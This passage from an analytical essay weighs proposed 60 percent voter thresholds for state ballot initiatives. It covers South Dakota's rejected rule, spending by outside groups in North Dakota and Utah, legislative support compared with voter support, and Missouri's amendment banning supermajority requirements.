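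A 60 percent rule would have blocked Marsy's Law by less than half a point, though a donor with that much money might well have won the missing votes. The correction would have passed under either rule, which supports the threshold because it suggests that an obvious mistake can attract enough votes to undo it. But the rule would also have blocked many other measures. South Dakota News Watch found that no measure passed in the state in the previous five years had exceeded 60 percent. Two other amendments exceeded 60 percent on the day South Dakotans rejected the threshold, including one requiring voters to be citizens.

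The blog watchingnd opposed a higher threshold in *Is It Time To Call The Legislature's Bluff?*, arguing that it makes campaigns more expensive, so that only rich outsiders could afford to run one. Roetman (2026), in *No Billionaires Here*, replied that outsiders already do well at a simple majority, and that a 60 percent threshold would force them to win over more of the state's residents. Both effects are possible, and neither writer offers evidence of which is larger.

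Outside money helped defeat these measures. The Fairness Project, a Washington, D.C., group that supports progressive ballot initiatives, spent more than $1.12 million against North Dakota's, according to Prairie Public's *North Dakota measure campaigns pull in large group donations* (2026). It also supplied over half of the almost $3.2 million that KPCW reports for the campaign against Utah's. The sponsor of the North Dakota measure blamed deceptive advertising for his defeat. Roetman likewise blamed advertisements that claimed, falsely as far as he could tell, that out-of-state billionaires were behind South Dakota's. If they were right, deceptive advertising led voters to reject a safeguard against persuasion campaigns.

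Still, South Dakota's legislators had backed the 60 percent rule by 61 votes to 5 in one chamber and 29 to 4 in the other, while only about 42 percent of voters supported it. Advertising alone can't easily explain a gap that wide. Edwards, in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*, notes that legislatures placed all of November's proposed restrictions on the ballot. But voters do not always reject such measures. From 2000 through August 2026, according to Edwards, they approved 17 of the 39 that would have added requirements or restrictions to the initiative and referendum process.

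Missourians went further in November and approved a citizens' amendment that forbids the legislature from requiring more than a simple majority for initiatives. They adopted it by simple majority and can repeal it the same way.
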